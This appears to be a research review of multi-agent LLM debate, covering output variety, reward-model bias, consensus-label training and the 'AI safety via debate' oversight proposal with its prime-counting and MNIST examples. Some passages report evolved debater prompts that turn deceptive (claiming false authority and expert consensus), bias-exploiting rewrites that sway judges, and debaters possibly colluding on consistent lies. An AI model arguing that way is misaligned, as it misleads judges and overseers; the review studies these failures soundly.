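A much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, scored each output for quality. To measure variety, the researchers ran each method 15 times on every prompt and compared the final outputs in groups of five. Their main measure, the Vendi score, starts from a five-by-five table K of how similar each pair of outputs is in meaning:

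Vendi score = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ)

Here λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K/5. The score is 1 if all five outputs are identical and 5 if they are completely distinct, so it acts as a count of the different outputs in the group. The results for argumentative writing were:

| Method | Quality, Qwen3-8B | Variety, Qwen3-8B | Quality, Gemma-3-12B | Variety, Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 73.7 | 1.52 | 82.1 | 1.71 |
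| Self-revision | 74.7 | 1.58 | 83.9 | 1.77 |
| Best of five separate answers | 74.2 | 1.54 | 82.4 | 1.72 |
| Debate, identical instructions | 80.6 | 1.47 | 84.9 | 1.68 |
| Debate, different expert personas | 82.3 | 1.67 | 85.0 | 1.75 |
| Debate with the proposed remedy | 82.8 | 2.24 | 85.1 | 1.92 |

Debate produced better outputs on all four tasks with both models. With identical instructions, it beat self-revision by 0.7 to 8.1 points. In the studies of short answers, by contrast, a vote over separate answers mostly did at least as well as debate. One reason for the difference may be that the baseline here used a small model to pick the best of five essays, which it may not do well.

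The quality scores seem fairly reliable. In 120 comparisons of debate with single answers or self-revision, Qwen3.5-397B agreed with the majority of three human readers 81 percent of the time, about as often as the readers agreed with each other.

The comparison still favours debate because five agents writing three times each produce 15 drafts, while the best-of-five baseline chooses from only five. A natural control would have five agents each revise their own draft twice without seeing the others' work, as in Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiment on questions with short answers. Without that control, part of the gain could come from revising five drafts instead of one.

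Debate reduced variety slightly when the agents had identical instructions. Averaged over the four tasks, variety scores were about 2 percent lower than for single answers with Qwen3-8B and 5 percent lower with Gemma-3-12B. The largest drop, from 2.69 to 2.44, was for Gemma's scientific ideas. When the agents had different expert personas, the final outputs were slightly more varied than single answers on every task.

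Nguyen and colleagues attribute the fall in variety to agents growing alike within a debate. Agents with identical instructions have no reason to stay different, and the majority view gradually replaces the others. They also argue that this convergence within each debate must make the results of separate debates more alike. But five groups could each reach agreement and still settle on five different essays, which may be why the measured loss is so small.

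Their remedy, Creative-MAD, gives each agent a way of thinking, such as logical, emotional or analogical, and repeats it in every round. Each agent also reads only the two drafts that differ most from its own. This raised variety by 26 percent for Qwen3-8B and 23 percent for Gemma-3-12B compared with debate under identical instructions, with little change in quality. In a small test, human readers found Creative-MAD's outputs more varied on 35 of 40 prompts. The main comparisons don't include agents that think in different ways but never read each other's drafts, so they don't show whether this variety requires debate.

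Assigned stances would also keep agents different from one another, which might protect variety in the same way. But they would only make the two sides differ, and a debate can still repeat the same few reasons for each side.

### How narrow a model's arguments are

In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured how much models repeat the same reasons. They collected 1,039 short essays from 195 debates in the New York Times series *Room for Debate*, which put a question to several invited writers, and 448 longer replies from 61 forums in the *Boston Review*. Five models from different developers (GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Minimax) wrote 23,381 essays on the same questions. None of these essays came from a debate between models.

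The models worked under three conditions. In the first, they saw only the question. In the second, they had to write a set of essays that differed from one another as much as possible. In the third, they received a position to argue, defined by one human writer's main argument, tone and anonymised biography.

A separate model extracted the main argument and supporting reasons from each essay and marked which ones substantially overlapped. An argument is unique if nothing else in its group overlaps with it. Since larger groups offer more chances of a match, the researchers calculated how often an argument would be unique in a sample of fixed size. In a group of n arguments, let dᵢ be the number of others that overlap with argument i. The unique rate for samples of m arguments is the average over i of

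C(n − 1 − dᵢ, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For example, if two of nine writers make the same argument, either of them has an even chance of being unique in a sample of five.

In the *New York Times* debates, 65.3 percent of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4 percent of the models' when they saw only the question. In the *Boston Review* forums, the rates were 78.6 and 18.4 percent. In one debate, on whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models answered that people should keep up essential hygiene but stop aiming for total sterility. Only two of the nine human writers said anything similar, while others wrote about religious purification or the futility of trying to control suburban life.

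The 3.4 percent figure probably understates how varied the models' arguments are. The researchers chose one representative argument from several essays by each model, then compared those five arguments with everything the human writers said, including their oddest ideas.

When Kim and colleagues asked for varied essays, the models' unique rates rose to between 45 percent for GPT and 82 percent for Gemini. A typical model still covered only about half of the different arguments people had made. The five models together recovered 98.1 percent of the arguments that several writers shared, but only 67.8 percent of those that a single writer made.

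Assigning a model a position fixes its main argument, so the model can vary only its supporting reasons. To compare these reasons fairly, the researchers looked at 16 debates in which people and models had written essays with the same main argument.

| Who wrote the essays | Unique supporting reasons |
|---|---|
| Human writers | 41.0% |
| Models that saw only the question | 9.1% |
| Models asked for varied essays | 22.9% |
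| One model given different writers' positions | 18.4% |
| Five models given the same writer's position | 6.8% |

Assigning positions to the models closed less than a third of the gap in variety between their essays and people's, and helped less than asking for varied essays. The models also tended to give general, hedged reasons, such as a claim that research supports a policy, while people more often cited a specific case, such as the flood damage from Hurricane Sandy.

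An assigned stance usually gives a model less information than these positions did, since it specifies only a side. It can guarantee that the training data includes an argument against mandatory organ donation, but every version may give the same few reasons. DEBATunE's seed arguments may not have helped much, since GPT-3.5 wrote them too and may have relied on those same reasons. An opponent could force a debater to find new reasons, but another copy of the same model may raise only the usual objections. Kim and colleagues' experiment can't show whether an opponent would lead to new reasons, because their models never had to answer one.

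Selecting the best arguments could reduce variety further. Kim and colleagues tested six automatic evaluators, including reward models, which developers use to score responses during training. All six tended to favor essays whose main argument others had also made, doing so in 59 to 75 percent of debates. When a person and a model made the same argument, five of the six favored the model's essay at least 89 percent of the time. A developer who kept only the speeches that such an evaluator scored highly would probably discard many unusual ones.

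Kim and colleagues didn't measure quality or accuracy, and some unusual arguments may be rare because they are weak. But the evaluators' preference for model-written essays is a reason to be cautious about the quality scores in the other studies, since models gave most of those scores too.

### What readers and judges reward

*Auditing Counterfire* (Verma, Jaidka and Churina, 2024) compared people's reactions to different styles of argument. Several models received relevant evidence and replied to political posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to dispute their opinions. One style relied on facts and references, and another asked the reader questions. In 10,000 rankings by 1,879 people, human replies beat GPT-3.5's in both styles.

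Verma and colleagues conclude that people preferred the questioning style to the evidence-based one, but their figures don't clearly support this. If the figures follow the order in which the styles are listed, GPT-3.5's average rank was 2.93 for questioning and 2.56 for evidence (lower is better). The human replies were nearly tied, at 2.24 and 2.19. They ranked better than GPT-3.5's in both styles, but that advantage looks dated, since readers in Robinson and colleagues' 2026 study ranked all nine model set-ups above every student for persuasiveness.

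Presentation can also sway people who judge a debate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge a debate in which two models accused different suspects in a detective story. For most of the debates, the researchers had a model rewrite one side's arguments to exploit a bias, for instance with jargon, extra length or logical fallacies. On average, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side. That side accused the real culprit only half the time, so the shift reflected style rather than truth. The figure may overstate the usual effect, because the researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one model judge.

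A judge's criteria matter more when the debaters adapt to them. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) compared debaters that adapted to win with debaters that adapted to help the judge find the truth. The study changed only the short strategy prompts that told the models how to argue, not the models.

The researchers started with 35 prompts in seven families, including logic, authority, emotional appeal and deception. Debaters using these prompts competed in a hidden-text setting, defending opposite answers to questions about a story. After each tournament, the researchers dropped the weaker half of the prompts in each family, and a model wrote new versions of the rest. They repeated this for 20 generations. As a control, they included one family of deliberately bad prompts and kept its weakest prompts instead.

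In the persuasion condition, a prompt's rating depended on how often it won. In the truth condition, two prompts formed a team, and their rating depended on how often the judge chose the correct answer. The debaters held opposite stances in both conditions, so the experiment compares two ways of rewarding them and doesn't test the effect of having an opponent.

Reedi and colleagues focus on the generalisation gap, which is accuracy on the questions used to select prompts minus accuracy on new questions. A large positive gap means the prompts worked mainly on the selection questions. The table gives the gaps in percentage points for three sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model.

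| Model | Persuasion, 3 questions | Truth, 3 questions | Persuasion, 100 questions | Truth, 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | −2.3 | 11.7 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| 32B | 1.5 | 3.3 | −0.3 | −1.9 |
| 72B | −7.1 | 2.6 | −0.4 | 2.8 |

The headline result, a 13.94-point advantage for persuasion, comes from the smallest model with only three questions for selection and three for testing. With 100 questions, the difference for that model nearly disappears. A smaller gap between accuracy on old and new questions also doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy, because a prompt that does equally badly on both has no gap. Besides the reward, the two conditions differed in the model's instructions for writing new prompts, which called for persuasiveness in one and truth-seeking in the other.

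In at least one run that selected for persuasion, prompts with higher ratings also led judges to more correct verdicts on new questions. But selecting for persuasion also favoured deception. In a run with the 7B model and 100 questions, logical prompts led for most of the 20 generations, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two. The evolved deceptive prompts told debaters to present themselves as leading authorities and claim wide agreement among experts. Reedi and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't reward persuasion alone. A training set of winning speeches could contain many deceptive claims, like the invented hospital figure in the organ donation debate.

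### Opposite stances on their own

Assigning opposite stances ensures that both sides are argued, even one that both models would reject. Whether an opponent improves either side's arguments is still unknown. A test would have to hold constant the model, the number of turns, the amount of text and the instruction to hold a position, and vary only whether the other model attacks, helps or says nothing. None of these studies did that, and DEBATunE's comparison with undebated statements changed several of these factors at once.

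Having a single model argue both sides can separate the effect of opposite stances from the effect of an opponent. In *Let's Argue Both Sides* (Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy, 2024), a model wrote arguments for and against each possible answer to a question, then chose the answer with the strongest case. In a variant, it listed what would have to be true for each answer to be right. Across 81 combinations of nine models and nine tests, arguing both sides beat both a direct answer and ordinary step-by-step reasoning in 38, and beat step-by-step reasoning alone in 47. These counts are generous because they appear to include wins by either version.

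The benefit of arguing both sides depended on the task. When Llama 3 8B rated the quality of arguments, its score rose from 66.0 with step-by-step reasoning to 73.5 with this method. On common-sense questions, its accuracy fell from 71.4 to 64.1 percent. Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy suggest that a capable model can abandon a correct answer after generating a good argument for a wrong one. They measured the final answers, not the quality of the model's own arguments.

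Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, came closer to varying only the opposition. Groups of two or three recent models discussed 50 opinion questions, with an instruction at each turn to be friendly, neutral or hostile. The models reported strong agreement with the previous speaker in 71 to 96 percent of replies under friendly instructions, depending on the group, but in only 10 to 19 percent under hostile ones. Even so, they chose the same option in their first and last answers at least 92 percent of the time. Hostile instructions can therefore produce many objections that rarely change a model's answer.

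The objections had a subtler effect on one model, Qwen3.8-27B. After a peer disagreed, its most likely rating of its own earlier statement fell from completely agreeing to mostly agreeing in 46 of 55 cases, although the probability of its chosen answer rose slightly. A model that had shifted this way might keep its conclusion in a closing statement but qualify its reasons, as model A did on organ donation. Qian didn't test whether the resulting arguments were better.

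There is also a theoretical argument that opposition is counterproductive. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) compares debaters who compete to win, debaters who seek consensus and debaters who collaborate. In the collaborative version, each debater's goal is to maximise

I(Y; mᵢ | X₀, M)

A debater's message mᵢ is informative to the extent that it reduces uncertainty about the correct answer Y, given the question X₀ and the transcript so far, M. According to the proof, competing debaters send uninformative messages, so the judge does no better than with the question alone. Consensus preserves some information but loses the disagreements. Collaboration preserves both, so it does at least as well as consensus.

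The proof assumes that debaters have these goals, but telling a model to collaborate doesn't guarantee that it will try to be informative. Competing models also don't always send empty messages. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, judges became more accurate when both debaters were better at winning, although the debaters had read a text that the judges couldn't see.

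## Training on the answers that debating models agree on

Most experiments that train a model on debate use consensus debate rather than debate between opponents, because only consensus debate can end in an agreed answer. A developer with thousands of questions and no answer key can have several copies of a model discuss each question, then train on the answer that most of them finish with as if it were correct.

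### One question through the recipe

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, used this method at Meta with three copies of a small model. In one of their questions, Sophia has driven 100 miles since she last filled her car, and she needed 4 gallons to fill it again. The problem is to find how far she can drive on a full 12-gallon tank. The car gets 100 ÷ 4 = 25 miles per gallon, so the answer is 25 × 12 = 300 miles.

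Each copy first answers alone, and the answers differ only because the model picks its words partly at random. Each copy then reads the other two responses, described in its instructions as "additional advice", and answers again. A program takes the most common final answer as the label and sorts the final responses by whether they reach it. The model then trains on the sorted responses.

In the debate about Sophia's car, two copies multiplied 4 by 12 and answered 48, while the third answered 300. After reading the other responses, the first copy repeated its answer with more confidence, and 48 became the label.

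The training method determines what the model learns from this mistake. With supervised fine-tuning, it learns to reproduce the reasoning that led to 48. With DPO, it receives two pairs, each with a response of 48 ranked above the response of 300. KTO, a related method that doesn't need pairs, treats the two responses with 48 as good and the one with 300 as bad.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model makes several new attempts at a question and learns from how each attempt's reward compares with the average. Here an attempt earns 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. For example, the label might be 48 when the correct answer is 300. If five of eight attempts give 48 and three give 300, the average reward is 0.625, so each 48 counts as +0.375 and each 300 as −0.625. This makes the model less likely to answer correctly.

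Most of the labels are right, although wrong ones are common. Samanta and colleagues checked 2,226 responses against the true answers and found that 68.0 percent of the majority responses were right, compared with 28.1 percent of the minority ones. A model trained on these labels therefore learns to favor responses that are mostly right, but more than a quarter of the responses it learns to avoid are also right. After a round of training, all three copies answered Sophia's question correctly.

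The recipe works less well if the model starts out weak. Three copies of Qwen-2B discussed GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and reached no majority on 45.6 percent of the questions. A random tie-break picked the "consensus" answer to those questions.

### What each method keeps

DebateGPT was an early version of this method, from 2024. *ACC-Collab* (Estornell, Ton and colleagues, 2025) describes it as using debate to produce better fine-tuning data for a single model, which then answered on its own. *Multiagent Finetuning* (January 2025) instead trains a group of models. They all start from the same base model, but each trains on a separate set of data from their discussions, so the group preserves several ways of reasoning and can keep improving for more rounds of training.

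Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Debate, Train, Evolve*, returned to a single model and used GRPO. If the debate settled on the answer y*, a new response y earns

2 × [y gives y*] + 0.5 × format + 0.5 × e^(−length/120)

The bracket is 1 if the response reaches the agreed answer and 0 if it doesn't. The format term rewards following a template, and the last term favours short responses, with length measured in tokens. The model learns only one answer from each debate, because the reward doesn't use the combined line of reasoning that the procedure extracts. Srivastava and colleagues nonetheless describe this as learning from the reasoning in debates.

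The study trained six open models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. After one round of training, the average score of a single model on GSM-Plus, a harder variant of GSM8K, rose by 8.9 points. That was 2.4 points higher than the average for a three-agent debate without training. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the average gain over the original models was 3.2 points. A second round of debate and training added little, and the smallest model lost some of its earlier gain.

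Samanta and colleagues kept the minority responses as well as the majority ones, since DPO and KTO use both. Both groups compared several ways of training on the same kind of debate. The table shows the average change in a single model's accuracy, in percentage points.

| Training method | Srivastava and colleagues: three models, GSM-Plus | Samanta and colleagues: four models, three maths tests |
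|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on majority responses or answers | +0.4 | −0.9 |
| DPO | +4.4 | +13.9 |
| KTO | not tested | +11.5 |
| GRPO | +9.3 | +5.9 |

Imitation barely helped in either study. This result is relevant to *Multiagent Finetuning* because Samanta and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on majority responses to represent that method. However, they trained for only one round, and the original was designed to keep working over many. Different methods performed best in the two studies. Srivastava and colleagues' GRPO reward also favored brevity and correct format, which may explain some of GRPO's lead in their experiment.

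Training on debates also made the models better at debating. After DPO, three copies of Llama-8B reached 59.7 percent on MATH, a set of competition-level problems, up from 32.8 percent.

### Majority labels and true answers

Samanta and colleagues found that true answers did not consistently make better labels than majority answers, even though majority labels contain so many errors. They compared the two using four models, two maths tests and four training methods. The majority labels produced the more accurate single model in 17 of the 32 comparisons, and the true answers did in 15.

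Accuracy dropped sharply in some of the runs with true answers. Llama-3B fell from 57.3 to 27.3 percent on GSM8K after KTO with true answers, which suggests unstable training. But when the researchers trained on three datasets at once, true answers and majority labels again gave similar results. Llama-3B with KTO reached 76.8 percent with true answers and 76.0 percent with majority labels.

The models may have been learning mainly to finish their responses in time rather than to do mathematics, which would make this result less surprising. To save computation, the researchers limited every response to 256 tokens, and the untrained Qwen-2B hit that limit before finishing on 82.8 percent of the MATH questions. An unfinished response has no answer for others to agree with, so majority responses are usually finished even when they are wrong. Training on wrong majority responses could therefore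 help a model finish in time almost as much as training on correct ones.

Samanta and colleagues attribute at least 69 percent of each gain to better reasoning rather than fewer unfinished responses. Their results with a 512-token limit make it hard to accept that this is true of every model. Doubling the limit from 256 tokens raised the untrained Qwen-2B from 10.4 to 32.8 percent on MATH, while training under the 256-token limit had raised it only to 22.6 percent. For Llama-3B, doubling the limit cut the benefit of training from 21.2 points to 6.4 on MATH, and from 10.8 points to slightly below zero on GSM8K.

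Other gains remained under the longer token limit. Qwen-2B improved by 24.6 points on GSM8K, compared with 27.8 under the short limit. In a separate test with a limit of 2,048 tokens, which was enough for every response to finish, training raised its score from 50.8 to 75.5 percent. So the method can teach a weak model more than how to write shorter answers, but the headline gains overstate how much more it learns.

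### Debate or vote

A majority answer doesn't require a debate, because a program can count answers that the models gave separately. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared this kind of vote with nine versions of consensus debate. The versions differed in which models read each other's answers and in whether the debate lasted two, three or five rounds. The vote had a higher average score over seven tests than any of the nine, with both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B.

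With Qwen, the vote's lead over the best version of debate came entirely from simple arithmetic, where the vote scored 99 percent and a two-round debate scored 76, below a single agent's 81. On the other six tests, the vote averaged 73.2 percent and the debate 73.4. With Llama, the vote also beat the two-round debate on those six tests, by 69.7 to 67.2 percent. Voting did particularly well on GSM8K, one of the datasets that both Srivastava and colleagues and Samanta and colleagues trained on, beating the two-round debate by 94.0 to 88.7 percent with Qwen and by 87.3 to 79.3 with Llama.

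Choi and colleagues explain the result with a mathematical model of an agent's beliefs. The agent has a weight for each possible answer and gives each answer with a probability proportional to its weight. When it reads a response, it adds 1 to the weight of the answer in that response. Suppose the correct answer has weight α out of a total of A, so that the agent is right with probability p = α/A. If it then reads n responses, of which c are correct, its new probability of being right is

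p′ = (α + c) / (A + n)

If all the agents start with the same beliefs, c is np on average. The average of p′ is then (Ap + np) / (A + n), which equals p. This makes p a martingale, a quantity that changes at random but whose expected next value always equals its present one. Debate may move a particular agent towards or away from the truth, but according to this proof it does neither on average.

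A small example shows why voting still helps. Five agents each have a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each is right 60 percent of the time. A majority vote among them is right 68.3 percent of the time. If they all read the five answers before voting, each agent becomes 70 percent likely to be right if four of the answers are right, and 50 percent likely if only two are. On average, each agent is still right 60 percent of the time. But a vote taken after this round is right only 66.7 percent of the time, because agents that have read the same answers tend to make the same mistakes.

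Voting amplifies whichever answer is already most likely. If each agent were right 40 percent of the time and all the wrong agents gave the same answer, a majority vote among five agents would be right only 31.7 percent of the time. The vote on Sophia's question went wrong in this way before any debate took place.

Of two other debates that Samanta and colleagues print, one produced a correct label and the other a wrong one. In the first, a shop takes 20 percent off an $80 jacket and $50 trousers. The agents first answered $156, $104 and $74, but after reading each other's work, all three gave the correct $104. In the second, a family has an 8 p.m. flight, must check in two hours early and needs an hour to reach the terminal. The agents first gave 7 p.m., 9 p.m. and 5 p.m. as the latest time the family could leave home. The third agent was right, but the first switched to 9 p.m., an hour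 after take-off. In both cases, a vote on the first answers would have been a three-way tie.

One objection to the proof is that its agents count answers without weighing the reasons for them. In the shop debate, the first agent changed its answer because it noticed it had added the discount instead of subtracting it. If correct reasoning persuades models more often than incorrect reasoning does, their beliefs will tend to become more accurate and the proof no longer applies. Choi and colleagues accept this. When they altered the debate so that correct responses had more influence than misleading ones, the altered version did better than ordinary debate.

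No one seems to have published a direct reply to their argument, but other researchers have tried to create this drift. Srivastava and colleagues told each agent to look for errors in its own reasoning, criticise two other responses, and add at least one new reasoning step if it changed its answer. On GSM-Plus, agents given these instructions gave up a right answer for another agent's wrong one 13 percent of the time, down from 28 percent, and debate was 3.7 points more accurate than with the usual instructions. The researchers didn't compare the improved debate with a vote.

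Estornell and colleagues instead train for the drift, with the help of true answers. One model, the actor, answers a question and another, the critic, gives feedback. At each turn, the researchers also generate one response that they have steered towards the correct answer and one that they have steered away from it. They then simulate a further round several times from each response and record how often it ends correctly. Call this rate r. If

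r(steered towards) − r(unsteered) ≥ ε

for some threshold ε, the model learns to prefer the steered response. If steering away from the answer lowers r by at least ε, the model learns to prefer the unsteered response over that one. This selects turns that changed the outcome for the better, whereas a majority label only records where the discussion ended. But it can't be used on questions without known answers, which are the ones for which majority labels would be most useful.

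### What debate adds to the training data

Voting can answer questions better than debate and still produce worse training data, because a model learns from whole responses and not just from labels. Samanta and colleagues used DPO to train four models on two maths tests, once on the majority of the first answers and once on the majority after debate. Training on the first answers improved a single model by 5.7 points on average, while training on the answers after debate improved it by 13.3. Debate gave the larger gain for every model on both tests. This is the strongest evidence in this report for using debate as a source of training data.

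However, the debate used more tokens than the vote. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula, a two-round debate among three agents uses as many tokens as 9 to 12 separate answers if the answers are at least as long as the questions. The vote used only three answers. A vote over nine or more would have given more reliable labels and more responses to choose from for training.

In the debate condition, the training data also included the other agents' responses. These don't seem to explain the condition's advantage, because a single model answered about as well when trained without them (51.9 percent on average) as with them (51.5 percent). Including them mattered more when the models went on to debate. On MATH, for instance, individual copies of Llama-8B were right 57.8 percent of the time after reading each other's work if they had trained with other agents' responses, and 51.5 percent if they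 hadn't.

Debate also didn't reliably make the individual answers more accurate before training. Between the first and second rounds, Qwen-2B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 23.0 to 35.1 percent. The other three models barely changed or got worse, and Llama-3B fell from 57.3 to 49.2 percent. The results for all but the weakest model roughly fit Choi and colleagues' argument. If second-round responses still made better training data, it may be because of how they were written. For example, they may have been more likely to finish within the 256-token limit, since an agent that has read two solutions doesn't have to search for a method.

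Srivastava and colleagues did not train a model on simple votes alone, but they did compare training sets with and without unanimous answers. They trained three models only on questions that the agents had disagreed about at first, and then on all questions, including those whose labels were unanimous votes because the agents had agreed immediately. The models improved by an average of 4.8 points with the first set and 9.3 with the full set. Qwen-3B gained 7.8 points from the full set but only 1.0 from the debated questions. Keeping only the debated questions would have lost about half the average gain, though the full set was also larger, which may explain part of the difference.

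### Records of debates instead of transcripts

*Parameters vs. Context* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) keeps more detail from each debate but very little of its wording. Its method, TRACE, is for models that look up documents before they answer. Such a model has to choose between the document and what it learned in training, and in the experiments the document is often wrong.

The model to be trained proposes answers, a stronger model criticises them, and a third decides when to stop, after at most five rounds. Huang and colleagues then compare every answer with the true one. For example, if the model knew the right answer but switched to a wrong one after reading a misleading document, they create a short record with the question, the document, both answers and a label marking the model's own knowledge as the better source. They keep at most two wrong answers from each debate. The model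 learns to reproduce the right answer and avoid the wrong one, with a penalty of −log(1 − p) on each token of the wrong answer, where p is the probability the model assigns to that token.

After training with TRACE, Qwen2.5-7B scored between 37.5 and 47.6 percent on three tests when the documents were misleading. It scored between 8.1 and 13.5 percent without training, and between 21.1 and 24.9 percent after ordinary supervised fine-tuning. When the documents were right, the TRACE-trained model scored between 86.9 and 91.1 percent, so it hadn't simply learned to ignore them.

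Huang and colleagues use records instead of transcripts so that the model doesn't learn the surface language of debate. This is sensible, since a model working alone doesn't need remarks about what other agents said. But they never trained a model on whole transcripts, so their results don't show that records are better.

They did test other parts of the method. The table gives average accuracy over six tests, three with correct documents and three with misleading ones.

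| Version of TRACE | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete method | 65.5% |
| Same model in every role of the debate | 64.1% |
| No debate | 62.8% |
| No rule for complete answers | 61.4% |

The version with debate scored 2.8 points higher than the version without it, and about half of that gain depended on using stronger models as critic and judge. The version without debate also trained on fewer answers, since it used only one response with the document and one without it. Some of the gain may therefore come from training on more wrong answers, which a developer could get by asking the model the same question several times.

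The largest contribution came from a penalty, unrelated to debate, for ending an answer before it was complete. Huang and colleagues added it because models trained on the records sometimes stopped too early, answering "First" instead of "First Lady of the United States".

### Why agreement is not evidence for opposed stances

No model in these experiments had to hold a position against another, so opposition can't explain any gains. The critic in TRACE comes closest because it looks for errors, but it doesn't have to argue for a wrong answer.

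The recipe also doesn't work when debaters argue opposed stances, because it needs them to agree on an answer to use as the label. Li and colleagues instead trained on one debater's closing statement, whose quality no answer key or vote can confirm.

Adding more debaters to obtain a majority would create a different problem, because Samanta and colleagues' best methods treat the minority's reasoning as an example of what to avoid. That is reasonable in arithmetic, where the minority is usually wrong. On a disputed moral or political question, it would train the model to stop making the less popular case, even when that case is well argued, whereas DEBATunE's purpose was to help models make such cases. Samanta and colleagues also warn that training on consensus may amplify a model's existing biases.

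Srivastava and colleagues also say that their method still needs testing on open-ended writing and dialogue, where two good responses may have no answer in common.

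## The proposal to train AI by debate, and the theory behind it

If two debaters never agree, a developer has no shared answer to train on, but can still reward the debater a judge prefers. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who all worked at OpenAI, proposed training models this way in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Most of the proposal is theory because, as Quanta Magazine notes, language models were then too weak to debate.

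Irving and colleagues wanted a method for tasks whose results people can't rate reliably, because a flaw may be too subtle for them to notice. A second model could point out the flaw, but it could also invent one, and then someone has to show that the criticism is wrong. In a debate, the models continue this exchange until a person can judge the remaining disagreement.

### The game

Two copies of a model each answer a question. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a person decides which of them said "the most useful true thing". The debate is zero-sum, and both copies learn by self-play.

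Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A debater who switches to Hawaii halfway through loses, because they have conceded that their original answer was wrong. The debaters follow one line of argument until neither can change the judge's mind, rather than listing everything relevant to the choice.

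A user of the trained model needs only the first move of a debate, which is the answer. Human judges are expensive, so the developer would also train another model to predict their verdicts and let it judge most of the debates. The proposal keeps only the verdict from each debate, so the speeches matter only for their effect on the judge.

The proposal depends on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, a model that expects its opponent to expose a lie will do better by telling the truth. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as a hypothesis that researchers have to test in each setting.

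The debaters choose their own answers and may both choose the same one, so neither is forced to lie. Most later experiments assign the stances instead, so one debater practices defending a wrong answer and is rewarded when it succeeds. But assigning stances makes the central claim easier to test, because if both debaters choose the right answer, the experimenter doesn't find out whether a lie would have won.

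Irving and colleagues discuss the worry that training a model to be as convincing as possible could be dangerous. One alternative is to reward both debaters when both seem honest, but then neither would have a reason to expose the other, and they could agree on a consistent set of lies.

### How one branch can settle a large question

Suppose Alice claims there are seven prime numbers from 1 to 16, and Bob disagrees. The correct answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). In a game that Irving and colleagues describe for much larger ranges, Alice must split her count between the two halves of the range, and Bob chooses which half to dispute.

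| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | True counts | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge, which doesn't know the true counts, checks only that each pair of halves adds up to the count above it, and then whether 15 is prime. Since 15 is 3 × 5, Alice loses. Two true counts can't add up to a false total, so at least one half of a false count is also false, and Bob can follow the false counts down to a single number. If Alice had claimed six and split her count honestly, Bob would have had no false half to choose.

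This tree has 16 numbers at the bottom, and the judge checks one. A tree with twice as many numbers needs only one more round, so a debate about a billion numbers takes about 30 rounds.

Irving and colleagues generalise the example with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. With perfect play, Alice wins a debate on question q if

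∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

In words, there is an opening statement x₀ for Alice such that, for every reply x₁ by Bob, there is a further statement x₂ for Alice, and so on, until H accepts her case. Without any statements, H can settle only the problems it can solve itself, which form the class P. With one statement from one model, H can settle problems whose solutions it can check, which form the class NP. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question and both models play perfectly, H can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. These include counting the primes in an enormous range and working out who wins a game of Go with a limit on turns.

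The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob has to know how many primes each half contains, even when the range is too large for any computer to count. The theorem also assumes that H applies its rules without error. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect practical models to handle all of PSPACE. The result is useful because it shows that a weak judge doesn't by itself limit what debate can settle.

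### The digit-image experiment

The proposal's only formal experiment used images rather than language. Two debaters saw an image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. One claimed the correct digit and the other a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels, four or six in total, to a judge. The judge, a small neural network, saw only those pixels and chose the claim that fitted them better.

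The researchers had already trained the judge to recognise digits from randomly chosen pixels. The table compares its accuracy on random pixels with its accuracy after a debate.

| Pixels revealed | Random pixels | Debate, liar not tied to one digit | Debate, liar commits to a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

When the liar committed to one wrong digit, the judge had only two digits to choose between in each game. The honest debater had to win nine such games, one for each wrong digit, so the narrower choice does not explain the improvement. Commitment mattered because a liar without it could adapt its lie to the pixels already showing, and won if the judge guessed any wrong digit.

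A search program, not a trained model, chose the debaters' pixels by trying out 10,000 continuations before each move, with full access to the judge. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the honest debater wins when both sides play well, but it can't show that training would produce honest models. The debaters also couldn't lie about a pixel's colour, only choose which pixels to show, whereas a language model can invent a statistic.

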